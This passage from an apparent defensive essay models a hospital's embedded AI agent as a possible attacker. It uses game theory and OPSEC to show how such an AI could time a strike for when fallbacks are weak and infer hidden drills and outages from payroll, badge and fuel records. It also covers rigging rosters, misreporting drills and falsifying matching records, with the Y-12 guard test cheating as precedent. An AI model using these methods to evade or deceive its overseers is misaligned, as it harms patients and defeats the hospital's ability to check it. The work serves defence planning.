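| 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0007 | 0.17 |

Independent fallbacks are a very strong defence. A second one cuts the watching attacker's chance of success from 0.84 to 0.035, and a third makes it negligible. But extra fallbacks do not reduce the relative advantage of watching. When weak days are very rare, an attacker that can watch for 90 days and wait for a weak one is about 90 times as likely to succeed as one that picks a day without watching.

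The common cause removes most of the benefit of adding fallbacks. On its own it gives the watching attacker a chance of about 0.16, however many fallbacks the hospital buys. Course notes from the University of Houston-Clear Lake give the example of a standby system in which both halves share one power supply and the switch between them. A hospital's two generators may draw on the same fuel tank, feed the same transfer switch and depend on the same mechanic.

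A hospital that already has two generators would therefore gain little from a third, which lowers the watching attacker's chance only from 0.19 to 0.17. If it already had three, halving the number of common-cause days would lower the chance to about 0.09. A separate fuel tank may well do more good than another generator and will probably cost less.

Test dates can also link fallbacks that are otherwise independent. If the hospital tests both generators on the same day each year, each has a 0.21 chance of a hidden fault just before the test, and the chance that both are broken is 0.046. If it tests them six months apart, the chance that both are broken peaks at 0.024, when one has gone twelve months without a test and the other six. Staggering the tests therefore roughly halves the value of the test calendar to an attacker, at almost no cost. Nuclear plants already stagger tests of their emergency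 generators, though they do it to keep one available while staff test the other.

### What waiting costs the attacker

An attacker that waits may lose its chance altogether. Let h be the chance that the hospital replaces or catches the AI on a given day. Each day, then, a weak day arrives with probability q and the wait ends with probability h. If both are small, the weak day comes first with probability of about

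q / (q + h)

Suppose the hospital replaces its AI about every six months, so h is 1/180. With q = 0.02, the weak day comes first with probability 0.78. If h is also 0.02, the probability falls to 0.5. If the AI gives itself away one day in twenty, as an inconsistent model might, the probability is 0.29.

Frequent replacement works much better when combined with redundancy. To hold the attacker's chance to 0.1, h must be nine times q. With a single fallback that is down 2% of the time, h must be 0.18, so the hospital must replace the AI or catch it within about six days. With two such fallbacks that fail independently, it would have about nine months. If a common cause could take down both, the hospital would lose most of that time.

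The formula also shows when an attacker would rather not wait. Let s be the attacker's chance of success against a ready fallback and w its chance against a weak one. If the fallback is ready today, the chance of success is s for acting now and w × q/(q + h) for waiting, so waiting is better only if h is less than q × (w/s − 1).

For the attacker above, with w = 0.5 and s = 0.05, waiting is the better choice as long as the daily risk is below 0.18. A much stronger AI might succeed 90% of the time against a ready fallback and 95% of the time against a weak one, so it would wait only if its daily risk were below about one in 900. This is why, as claimed earlier, readiness matters most for an AI of middling power. Raising the daily risk, h, helps even when the hospital catches nobody, because it leads the attacker to act on an ordinary day.

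### Inspectors and offenders

In these calculations, the hospital follows a fixed routine and only the attacker makes choices. Game theory studies situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does, and several of its standard models deal with this kind of problem.

The oldest of these models are inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch an offender. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a basic version. The offender breaks the rules if the inspector never comes and obeys if the inspector always comes, but constant inspection then uses resources without catching anyone. Neither side can settle on one choice, so both randomise. An offender who gains g from an offence and pays a penalty p if the inspector is there is indifferent between offending and obeying when the inspector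 comes with probability g/p. If the penalty is four times the gain, the inspector comes one day in four. An offender who could see each morning whether the inspector was coming would break the rules on the other three days and never pay the penalty.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a game over several periods, which builds on a classic model by Dresher. The inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the offender can count the visits already made. A hospital can read "visit" as a drill or an unannounced check, when staff are alert and an attack would fail.

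The smallest case has two months, one visit, and a penalty equal to the gain from one successful offence. If the offender sees nothing, the inspector can choose a month at random, and the offender's expected gain is zero. An offender who can count visits does better because a visit in the first month makes the second month safe. The inspector's best reply is to visit in the first month only one time in three. The offender then gains 1/3 on average, either by offending in the first month or by waiting and offending in the second only if the visit has already happened. An offender who has seen the inspector's schedule picks the month without a visit and gains 1.

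With six visits over twelve months, the offender who sees nothing still gains zero. The one who counts visits gains about 0.18 by von Stengel's formula, and the one with the diary again gains 1. An attacker therefore gains something from knowing about past drills, but far more from knowing about future ones. The hospital's agent knows about both, since it files the reports and books the dates.

Some openness can help the inspector. Von Stengel also considers "inspector leadership", in which the inspector publicly commits to a randomised schedule, so the offender knows the odds of a visit but not which days the visits will fall on. The offender then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment.

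### FlipIt and the timing of tests

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, devised a game about stealthy takeovers of computer systems. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any time by paying a cost, and each wants to hold it for as much of the time as possible. As *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a recent extension to insiders, explains in its account of the rules, neither player knows who has control until it makes a move of its own.

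The defender's best timing depends on what the attacker can see. If neither side learns anything during play, regular moves from a random starting time beat any pattern of random gaps with the same average. But if the attacker finds out when the defender last moved, regular moves are a poor defence, because the attacker can strike just after each one and hold the resource until the next. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can make this knowledge useless by choosing completely random gaps, so that the time since the last move doesn't help predict the next. In their experiments, the defender did even better by adding a fixed pause before each random gap.

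A generator test resembles a defender's move in FlipIt, because it restores the generator to working order and the tester doesn't know beforehand whether it was broken. If a hospital tested at completely random times, as this resemblance might suggest, the generator would be unavailable more often, because some gaps between tests would be very long. With λ = 0.02 and random tests that average one a year, average unavailability rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

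Completely random tests may not defeat an AI that watches them. In FlipIt, they make the date of the last move useless to the attacker, but in a hospital that date stays useful because a generator is more likely to be broken the longer it has gone without a test. An AI that files the test records could wait for a gap of two years, when the chance of a hidden fault is 0.38. Milder randomness leaves the generator unavailable much less often. If the hospital picks each gap at random between nine and fifteen months, average unavailability stays at about 0.11. The AI can no longer be sure when the next test will come, although it can still tell when one is overdue.

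FlipIt also supports the earlier point about the drawbacks of waiting. Van Dijk and colleagues found that a defender who moves fast enough can drive the attacker out of the game, provided that each move costs the defender much less than it costs the attacker. They recommend cheap, frequent resets, such as rebooting servers and refreshing virtual machines. The equivalent for an embedded AI would be restarting it often from a clean copy with no memory of earlier sessions, though it could still use its workplace records as a memory.

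*FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes FlipThem, one extension of the game to several resources. In one version, the attacker must take every resource, and in the other a single resource is enough. Two generators that can each power the whole hospital fit the first version. A generator and its only transfer switch fit the second, since losing either one leaves the hospital without backup power.

### Public odds and a hidden draw

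In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits first to a randomised plan for protecting its targets. The attacker learns how likely each target is to be protected, then chooses what to attack. These games have been used in practice for years. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) lists patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, the protection of critical infrastructure and the defence of wildlife against poachers.

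In these games, the policy is the set of odds and the state is the day's draw. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, compare an attacker that sees the actual arrangement of a network's sensors with one that knows only the odds of each arrangement. If the attacker sees the draw before it acts, randomising cannot improve on the best fixed arrangement, so the whole benefit of randomising comes from keeping the draw hidden.

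Lin and colleagues prove that when the defender's loss is always a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain, an attacker that knows the odds of the fallback being ready does no better than one that must choose without knowing them. A hospital could therefore announce that a reserve team will be on call one weekend in three, chosen at random, and lose little by doing so. But the random choice would have no benefit if the AI that builds the roster could see which weekends were chosen.

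*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) looks at defenders who are unsure whether the attacker can observe the odds that each target is protected. If the attacker can hit only one target and the game meets a further technical condition, the defender can use the same plan either way. This isn't true in general if the attacker can hit several targets at once. An AI that could disrupt the medication lists and the bed assignments on the same night would be that kind of attacker.

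### When seeing the defence makes a difference

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) quantifies what an attacker gains from seeing a defence. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step choices whose results depend partly on chance.) The intruder in the model is already inside a network and moves from one weak point to the next towards a target. The defender places a limited number of detectors. The intruder may see exactly where the detectors are, have only beliefs about where they are, or know nothing about them.

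The clearest case is a network with six nodes. Two short routes lead to the target, one through node B and one through node C, and each succeeds with probability 0.80 if no detector is in the way. A longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. An intruder that can see the detector takes a short route that avoids it and succeeds with probability 0.80. If the intruder instead believes that the detector is equally likely to be at any of the four nodes on the way, it still picks a short route but runs into the detector one time in four, which lowers its chance of success to 0.60.

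In larger networks, how much the intruder gained from its information depended on the layout. Kouam and Rass tested a 16-node map of the weaknesses in the MiR100, a mobile robot that carries goods inside buildings. A few of the nodes lie on most of the routes. The best places for the detectors and the intruder's success rates were the same in all three cases, because the intruder had so few routes to choose from that it would do the same thing whatever it knew.

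Information did matter in Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application whose map has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack. No single node blocked all four, so the intruder's best route depended on where it thought the detectors were, and the best defence was different in each case. With good placement, the intruder's success fell from about 0.375 when one node was protected to 0.09 when five were.

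Information helps an attacker only if it could change what the attacker does, so a hospital can check whether knowing the state of its fallback would make a difference. If the fallback were equally ready every night, an AI that could read every maintenance ticket would gain nothing by choosing which night to attack. If all emergency power passes through one transfer switch, an attacker that can reach the switch has little need to track the condition of the generators, and the hospital should protect the switch before hiding the tickets.

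The intruder in Kouam and Rass's model chooses a route rather than a day, but can move only while the defender is away. Its chance of finishing a step in time therefore has the same form as q/(q + h), and its chance of finishing a whole route is the product of the chances for each step. If the intruder moves twice as fast as the defender returns, a two-step route succeeds with probability 0.44 and a five-step route with probability 0.13. Similarly, an AI whose plan needed three weak days in succession, each with a 0.78 chance of coming in time, would complete the plan less than half the time.

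Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements, because they think organisations find random ones hard to carry out. This distorts the value of seeing the detector, because an intruder that knows a fixed policy also knows the state, so knowing the policy looks just as valuable. If the defender in the six-node network instead tossed a coin each time to choose between B and C, an intruder that knew about the coin but not the result would succeed with probability 0.40, while one that saw the result would still succeed with probability 0.80. Randomising makes knowledge of the policy much less useful than the original example suggests, and it doubles the gap in success probability between an intruder with only beliefs and one that sees the result, from 0.20 to 0.40.

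The defender can also be better informed than the attacker. *When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) simulates a company network in which the defender knows which decoys are active and the attacker can only guess. Switching decoys at well-chosen moments made the attacker 25–50% less likely to reach a critical asset. An embedded AI could reverse this advantage.

### When only part of the draw leaks

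An AI may see only part of the fallback. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Security Games with Information Leakage* that the security systems then in use all assumed that attackers could see none of the day's draw. They name insiders as one way that assumption could fail.

In one example, two guards protect four targets. The defender gains 1 if the attacker strikes target 1 or 2 while it is guarded, and loses 2 if it is unguarded. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. If no information about the guards' positions leaks to the attacker, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, and breaks even on average.

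Now the attacker learns each day only whether target 1 has a guard. The damage depends on which pairs of targets the defender covers. If the guards always cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, this reveals where both guards are, and the defender's average result falls from 0 to −4/3. With a more varied set of pairs, the average loss is 8/9, even though each target has a guard as often as before.

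The best plan limits the loss to 1/3. It keeps one guard on target 1 every day and moves only the other guard, who covers target 2 on five days in nine and targets 3 and 4 on two days in nine each. The attacker can still see target 1, but because that target is always guarded, seeing it reveals nothing about the other three. Xu and colleagues show that finding the best plan is computationally hard in general but manageable when only a few targets can leak.

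If a hospital's mechanic comes in at weekends only when a generator is out of order, an AI that sees the weekend roster can tell that something is wrong without reading any maintenance tickets. The hospital could prevent this by having the mechanic work every weekend, so that the roster looks the same whether or not the generators work.

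## Inferring readiness from data that does not mention it

As the mechanic's weekend roster showed, an AI agent can infer a fact even when the record of it is withheld. A broken generator changes how people spend their time, what the hospital buys and which doors its staff open. A hospital that hides its maintenance tickets from an agent therefore has to consider what other data the agent could use to reconstruct them.

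### Operations security

Armed forces have worked on this problem since the 1960s, calling it operations security, or OPSEC. An indicator is a harmless-looking fact from which someone can infer a secret, and OPSEC means finding your own indicators before an opponent does. NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a partly declassified history from the US signals intelligence agency, traces OPSEC to the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing was doing less damage than planners had expected, and enemy forces often seemed to know that the aircraft were coming. American officers doubted that North Vietnam could read their best codes or had enough spies to learn of every raid. They concluded that their own forces were giving the raids away, and a team code-named Purple Dragon investigated how.

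The team studied each operation step by step from the enemy's point of view, paying special attention to small details. For example, international aviation agreements required B-52 bombers to file a flight plan and request an altitude when they passed from one air traffic control zone to another. Controllers then published a notice of the route, altitude, and entry and exit times, and broadcast it to neighbouring centres. In December 1966, two North Vietnamese stations sent out warnings of 34% of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after the Americans had acted on the team's advice, the stations warned of only 5%, less than half an hour ahead.

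Other operations were harder to hide. North Vietnamese radar already watched the fighter-bombers that raided the North, so the team decided that changing the refuelling aircraft's radio procedures would complicate the tankers' work and barely shorten the warning the North received. Improvements also tended not to last. NSA concedes that an enemy who lost one good source usually searched until it found another.

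American analysts used the same kind of reasoning. They had intercepted short, formulaic Morse messages involving Chinese forces in North Vietnam, and on a hunch they compared the messages with the dates of American raids. The messages matched one group of raids almost perfectly, and they stopped when the bombing paused over the winter of 1965–66. An AI with several years of hospital records could likewise learn what its indicators mean by comparing them with past outages.

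The doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides OPSEC into five steps. In a hospital worried about its own AI, they might go like this:

1. Identify the critical information, such as which nights the second generator is out of service.
2. Analyse the threat, which here means listing everything the agent can read.
3. Look for vulnerabilities, meaning indicators that the agent could collect and interpret in time to use them.
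4. Assess the risk, and compare the harm the agent could do with the cost of hiding each indicator.
5. Apply the countermeasures that are worth their cost, then check whether they work.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe what makes an indicator useful. It may have a recognisable signature or be associated with another activity, and an activity's signatures and associations together form its profile. How long and how often an observer sees the indicator also matters. The most reliable clue is a contrast, a departure from the usual profile, because an observer only has to notice the change, not understand it. Even a modest AI could spot a contrast in a payroll file, since this takes only simple statistics.

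In an ordinary week, the hospital agent would see many of the doctrine's examples: staffing levels, the experience of the staff, the supply of spare parts, visits by repair teams, urgent calls for maintenance workers and test schedules. Indicators mostly come from routine administrative, physical or technical actions, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Directive Number 298*, which made OPSEC a requirement for US agencies with national security missions. ODNI's *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the office that oversees American intelligence, recommends the same steps to businesses. A presidential memorandum issued after the directive, summarised in ODNI's *Operations Security*, extends the requirement to every executive department, including the one that runs the veterans' hospitals.

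A countermeasure can become an indicator too. The doctrine's example is camouflage on a building that previously had none, which suggests that something is about to happen there. If the hospital restricted access to generator tickets only while a generator was broken, the restriction would reveal the fault. To avoid this, the hospital would have to restrict access all the time.

### Permitted questions and forbidden answers

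Database designers face a version of this called the inference problem, in which users can combine permitted answers to deduce information that the database withholds. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a company that does not disclose individual salaries. Someone asks one AI agent for the highest salary in a department and another agent for the name of the person who earns it. Each answer looks harmless, and each agent has access to only its own half of the exchange, but the two answers together disclose that person's salary.

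Totals can reveal a single item in the same way. Suppose the hospital lets its agent see how much diesel the generators burned in this month's tests, but not which of them ran. If testing one generator burns 150 litres and the total is 150, only one of the two generators ran.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether AI agents could prevent such combinations. In each of its 119 scenarios, several agents each held one harmless table. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. An attacking model questioned them in turn and tried to work out, for instance, that a named man with no diagnosis was monitoring his own heart. When the defending agents only reasoned about each question before answering, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases.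 The researchers had given the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, so this result measures how easily the tables can be combined but not how often a model would think to combine them.

In one defence, each agent tried to guess what the questioner was after. The agents blocked 89–97% of the sensitive questions, but success on legitimate tasks fell from about 65–76% to 53–62%. A better defence let the agents pool their records of past questions and gave each of them a veto. They then blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions, and legitimate tasks succeeded 66–70% of the time.

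Limiting leakage from each system separately is not enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses chains of agents that pass their output along, and measures leakage by mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another). Even if every agent stays within its own limit, the chain can leak considerably more. A hospital that approves its rostering tool, purchasing tool and email assistant one at a time could therefore end up with an unsafe combination, even if each tool is safe on its own.

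### The hospital without its maintenance tickets

Suppose the hospital follows only part of this advice. It moves the generator tickets and drill plans to a system the agent cannot read, but lets the agent keep its other work. On a Thursday in August, the fuel pump on the second generator fails.

The agent prepares the payroll, which shows that a mechanic worked five hours of overtime that evening. The generator room normally has two badge entries a week, but by Saturday it has had nine, two of them on a visitor's badge. Purchasing has a ticket for a part due by courier on Tuesday, with a supplier's number but no description. The hospital usually orders diesel in the days after the monthly test but has ordered none this month, which suggests that the test did not happen. Electricity data could provide more evidence, since CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that readings such as voltage and temperature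 can reveal patterns of activity.

Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. The mechanic may have been fixing a lift, the visitor may have been an insurance surveyor, and the tank may have been full. The innocent explanations are much less likely to all hold in the same three days. The agent can also look up the part number in an old invoice. If it still has last year's tickets, it can check what overtime, badge entries and fuel orders looked like the last time a generator failed.

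An unannounced drill, a test whose date the hospital hides from the people being tested, leaves traces of a different kind. The agent tries to book a meeting for the following Thursday afternoon and finds that the preparedness coordinator, the nursing director and the head of security are all marked busy from one until four, with no subject given. Two outsiders have parking permits for that afternoon. The nursing director has asked for three extra nurses on the afternoon shift, though the hospital expects no more patients than usual, and somebody has already approved the overtime.

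No document the agent can see mentions a drill. But three senior people rarely have the same private gap in their calendars, and the extra nurses suggest that someone wants the wards covered while others are occupied. As the inspection games showed, knowing the date of a future check helps an attacker far more than knowing the dates of past ones. The hospital could make the drill harder to infer by putting private gaps in the same calendars every week.

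### What one indicator is worth

The value of an indicator depends on how often it appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose the fallback is down on 2% of days, and the mechanic works overtime on 80% of those days and on 5% of normal days. In 1,000 days, there are 20 outage days, 16 of them with overtime, and 980 normal days, 49 of them with overtime. The fallback is therefore down on 16 of the 65 overtime days, so seeing overtime raises the probability of an outage from 2% to about 25%.

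An AI that struck on such a day would be wrong three times out of four. A second indicator of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises its chance of being right to 84%, and a third raises it to 99%. Payroll and badge records are not independent, because a mechanic who comes in for overtime also has to swipe a badge, so the badge records add little. A missing fuel order is better evidence because it has a different cause.

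By a rough estimate from these figures, hiding the tickets removes only about a quarter of the advantage of watching. If days are independent, an attacker that can read the tickets and wait up to 90 days has a 0.84 chance of finding a day when the fallback is down. An attacker that must instead wait for two independent indicators to appear on the same day has about a 0.63 chance of striking during an outage. If only one indicator were left, that chance would be about 0.25. A blind attacker's chance is 0.02.

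### A measure for partial concealment

Readiness is usually a matter of degree, so a second measure treats it as a score. Suppose the score is normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. The AI cannot see the score, but it has a normally distributed signal whose correlation with the score is ρ. A ρ of 1 means the signal tracks readiness perfectly, and a ρ of 0 means it provides no information about readiness.

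If the AI picks the worst-looking of 100 days, the signal on that day will be about 2.5 standard deviations below its average, because that is the expected minimum of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution. The true score follows the signal only in proportion to ρ, so on average it is 2.5 × ρ × 10 points below the mean:

expected readiness on the chosen day = 80 − 25ρ

| Correlation ρ | Expected readiness on the chosen day |
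|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.2 | 75 |
| 0 | 80 |

Halving the correlation halves what the AI gains from choosing which day to act. Partial concealment therefore brings a proportional benefit, so a hospital has reason to hide some of the data even if it cannot hide all of it.

The formula gives an upper bound on the AI's gain, since it assumes that the AI can compare all 100 days before choosing. In practice, the AI would have to take or refuse each day without knowing what comes later. This doesn't help the hospital much, because with independent days and the best possible stopping rule, the expected score is still about 80 − 23ρ.

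Several weak signals can also combine into a strong one. Four signals that each have a correlation of 0.5 with readiness, with independent errors, have a combined correlation of about 0.76. Expected readiness on the chosen day then falls from 67.5 to about 61.

### What language models inferred in experiments

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on organisations. Al Ameen invented sixteen firms, each with a set of private facts and an 18-month public record of documents such as job advertisements, filings and interviews. Four language models read each firm's whole record and answered 128 questions that a rival or a buyer might ask, such as whether a takeover was pending. Al Ameen told them to answer only from the record and to say when the evidence was insufficient. The baseline was a rule that ignored the record and gave the most common answer to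 each question.

There were 1,842 answers to score across the sixteen firms. Al Ameen later added 64 articles and interviews that stated 363 of the missing facts in ordinary prose, and reran the same models.

| Reader | Questions answered | Correct | Share of answers correct | Correct with the added articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 998 | 479 | 48% | 479 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 55 | 56% | 254 |
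| Llama 3.1 8B | 345 | 185 | 54% | 440 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 307 | 148 | 48% | 351 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 508 | 212 | 42% | 445 |

With the original records, the models' answers were about as reliable as the guesses. For 56 of the 128 questions (44%), no reader, including two versions of Al Ameen's own software, found the right answer for any firm. The questions that no reader attempted included how many months of cash a firm had left and how long it would need to approve an alternative supplier, which is a question about a fallback. Once the articles supplied the facts, every model gained around 200 or more correct answers.

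The results for individuals were similar. Al Ameen invented sixteen people and gave the models either their public posts or a private archive of searches, messages, calendars and locations. The most common answer was fully correct for 53% of the 1,515 facts. When a fact counted as found if any of several models got it right, the models found between 53% and 70%, depending on the version of the records. Much of the models' apparent skill at inferring facts about individuals therefore comes from guessing what is true of the average person.

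This matters for fallbacks because the answer to "is the generator down tonight?" is usually no. An AI that always answered no would be right 98% of the time but would have learned nothing about when to act. A useful test would measure how well a model identifies the few nights when the generator is down. None of these experiments did that, and none used rosters, badge logs or fuel orders.

Real companies do leak information through their routine records. Al Ameen also examined public logs of the security certificates that websites use. The log for Palantir, a software company, listed 483 numbered servers in August 2026, up from 38 in October 2023. This amounts to a running count of the company's installations, and finding it required only counting, not a language model.

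### Whether strong models make concealment hopeless

One could object that a capable AI will find patterns no security officer has thought of, so hiding a few records only gives the hospital false confidence. This is partly right. People cannot list every indicator, and a single pass over the records of all sixteen firms cost Al Ameen only between three cents and $2.73, depending on the model. The models in that experiment were also far from the strongest available. The count of unanswerable questions was 61 before Al Ameen added the last reader, which lowered it, and a better reader might lower it again.

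But the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that no calculation on a set of records can yield more information about the generator than the records already hold. A stronger model can get closer to that limit but cannot pass it. The hospital should therefore judge its precautions by what the agent's data contain rather than by what the current model can find in them.

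It can also lower the limit. For each of 188 facts that appeared in a single sentence, Al Ameen replaced that sentence with a true but vaguer one, so that "board of directors" became "senior governance". None of the four models could recover any of the facts afterwards. Deleting the sentences worked equally well but took more editing and left gaps that a reader might notice. Adding harmless true sentences around the facts did not help.

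Al Ameen acknowledges that this was an easy case because each fact had only one source. But the failed fuel pump left traces in the payroll, the badge log, the purchasing system and the fuel account, and the hospital would have to deal with all of them. A change in the records can also attract attention. Al Ameen cites a retailer whose investors estimated its sales from its order numbers and noticed when it started to skip numbers.

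Adding noise works, but hiding a strong signal takes a lot of it. If the agent saw the readiness score itself, which has a standard deviation of 10 points, with random error added, the error would need a standard deviation of about 17 points to bring the correlation down to 0.5, and about 49 points to bring it down to 0.2. Breaking the link between the indicator and the fault is often easier. If the hospital orders the same amount of diesel on the first of every month, the order gives no information about whether the test took place. If the hospital gives the mechanic other overtime work, so that overtime appears on 20% of normal days instead of 5%, seeing overtime raises the probability of an outage to only about 8%.

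Delaying the tickets an agent sees works well for faults that people repair quickly. Suppose again that an outage lasts five days on average and that the fallback is down 2% of the time. If the agent learns of an outage a week late, there is about a 22% chance that the generator is down that day. After two weeks, the chance is 6%. The mechanic still sees the ticket at once, but someone other than the agent has to chase a late delivery. Old tickets are also still of some use to an attacker, which can learn from them what overtime and badge entries look like during an outage.

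Neither method does much about staffing. To draw up next week's roster, the agent must know accurately and in advance who will be on leave. If the hospital is weak on the night its experienced nurses are away, the agent will know the date before anyone else does.

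## When the AI keeps the drill records and sets the roster

An AI agent that writes the nursing roster knows which night the experienced nurses will be away, and it could have scheduled them differently. If it also files the drill reports, it can mislead everyone else about how prepared the staff are that night. An embedded AI may therefore be able to see the readiness of its fallback, misreport it and lower it. Hiding information from the AI limits only what it sees. An agent that has never read a maintenance ticket can still put all the new nurses on one shift or describe a failed drill as a success.

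Misreporting also weakens a fallback, because people repair only what they know is broken. Suppose, as before, that a generator fault lasts five days on average and the fallback is down 2% of the time. If the agent marks each repair as finished when it isn't, the fault goes unnoticed until the next monthly test, about 15 days later on average, and then takes five days to repair. This raises the fallback's downtime to about 7.5%. If the agent also writes the test report, it could hide the fault until a power cut.

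The false entry also hides the fault from staff, so they can't prepare for it. If they knew the generator was broken, they could rent a mobile one, postpone operations or keep a mechanic on call.

An AI that can lower readiness doesn't have to wait for a weak day to occur by chance. With a single fallback and a new AI about every six months, an attacker that could only watch had a 0.78 chance of seeing a weak day before it was replaced. If it could also use the roster to arrange one weak night every two weeks, the same rough formula gives a chance of 0.93. To keep that chance to 0.1, the hospital would have to catch or replace the AI within about a day and a half.

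### Guards who won every mock attack

People have falsified readiness without AI. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. Its guards are like a fallback because they rarely have to do the hardest part of their job, so managers judge them by tests and records.

Because a live mock attack at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000, the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only selected ones. On 26 June 2003 it staged four. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but the guards won all four. The site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry, which led to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

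The inspectors found that two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did. But the inspectors watched the simulations themselves and saw that certain events would show a defender which attack was under way. They concluded that nobody should rely on the results. The manager had noticed the problem only because he could compare the outcome with a prediction made before the test.

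The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and even which wall the attackers would choose, and that guards had positioned trucks to serve as barricades. Some had disabled the laser equipment that registers hits by removing its batteries or smearing mud or Vaseline on the sensors.

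Managers allegedly swapped in better-prepared guards for those due to take part. They also allegedly armed the guards who normally covered for colleagues' medical appointments and sick leave, and held them ready to join in. That could add six or seven responders to an ordinary shift.

Most of this rests on testimony. The inspectors found it credible but had no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on secret details. They said training concentrated on the site's weakest points, as the tests did, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for advance notice. The account of extra responders has stronger support, because a Wackenhut official had admitted to a senior DOE official that past tests had used them.

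Substituting staff for a test requires no false record. The roster correctly lists who was on duty, but the test measures a shift with unusual staffing. The hospital's agent could do the same thing, because it books the drill and builds the roster. It could schedule the most experienced nurses for Thursday's drill, truthfully report the good result, and leave the new staff to cover Saturday.

Wackenhut's remedy was to take a "snapshot" of where the guards were at a given moment and start the exercise with those people in those places. A hospital could copy this by starting a drill with whoever is on the ward when the preparedness coordinator walks in. The DOE Office of Inspector General also questioned whether a contractor that defended the site in the tests should help plan them, as Wackenhut had. An agent that plans drills, chooses who takes part and writes up the results has an even larger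 role than Wackenhut did.

### Training hours that existed only on paper

The inspectors returned after someone alleged that a guard had received credit for training that never took place, and their findings appear in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Training at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation* (2005). The approved plan required officers of the special response team, who would face the most capable attackers, to do 154 hours of combat refresher training a year. Those in the sample had done 89 hours on average, but their training transcripts credited them with all 154. One transcript listed 12 courses on a single day. The plan allotted 24 hours to those courses, but the officers had spent four and a half hours on them.

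Wackenhut then passed the planned hours on to DOE in its quarterly reports. Some guards also signed attendance rosters for on-the-job training they never received. They told the inspectors that they could sometimes sign if they said they didn't need the training. The inspectors also found four forged signatures but could not find out who had forged them.

They found the missing hours by comparing training transcripts and attendance rosters with payroll and site-access records. Payroll and site-access records are kept for other purposes, so whoever inflated the training hours probably had little reason to alter them, and may not have been able to.

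Managers at Oak Ridge argued that hours were the wrong measure. They said that guards trained until they met a standard, and that outside evaluations had found the training's quality acceptable. The objection is reasonable, and the inspectors did not assess the programme's overall effectiveness. But another DOE office had found some tactical skills deficient that same year, and guards at a comparable site completed close to 100% of their planned hours. Even if the Oak Ridge guards were fully ready, DOE could not have learned this from records that showed planned training instead of the training guards actually did.

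### A test with the answers attached

In August 2012, after a security breach at Y-12, DOE inspectors prepared a written test for the guards. The night before the test, an inspector noticed a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The contractor's staff had given the test and its answers to captains, lieutenants and guards, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). The staff said they had mistaken it for a training aid and had not noticed the heading that marked it as a test, but the inspector general's office did not find this credible.

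DOE had first sent the test by encrypted email to a few trusted people. One of them worked for the company that ran the site, because federal officials often knew too little about guard operations to review the questions. An organisation that relies heavily on an AI could have the same problem. If only the agent has detailed information about the roster, the equipment and past drills, managers will be tempted to let it write the test for its own fallback.

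The same inquiry found an altered record. One officer had warned colleagues by email that it would not be good for a guard to be holding the questions during an audit. The contractor's formal response to the affair later included two versions of that email, one without the warning. The officer said he had considered changing the email, decided against it because several people had the original, and printed the edited version by mistake. The inspectors could not establish whether that was true.

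He said that other people's copies deterred him. Those copies would offer less protection if the recipients had read only an AI's summary of the original.

### If one AI kept all the records

Someone at Oak Ridge would have had to change the payroll and site-access records too for them to match the false 154 hours. An AI that could write to all these systems could do it alone. It could relabel 65 hours of patrol as training without changing anybody's total pay, so no officer would have reason to complain. It could then change the door entries to match. Inspectors who compared the records would find that they agreed, and would trust the false figure more than if they had seen only a transcript.

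Comparing records therefore works only if at least one of them is outside the AI's control. Letting an AI read a door log that it cannot write to does not add to the risk of falsification. But the inspector must get the log directly from the badge system, because an AI asked for it could return an edited copy.

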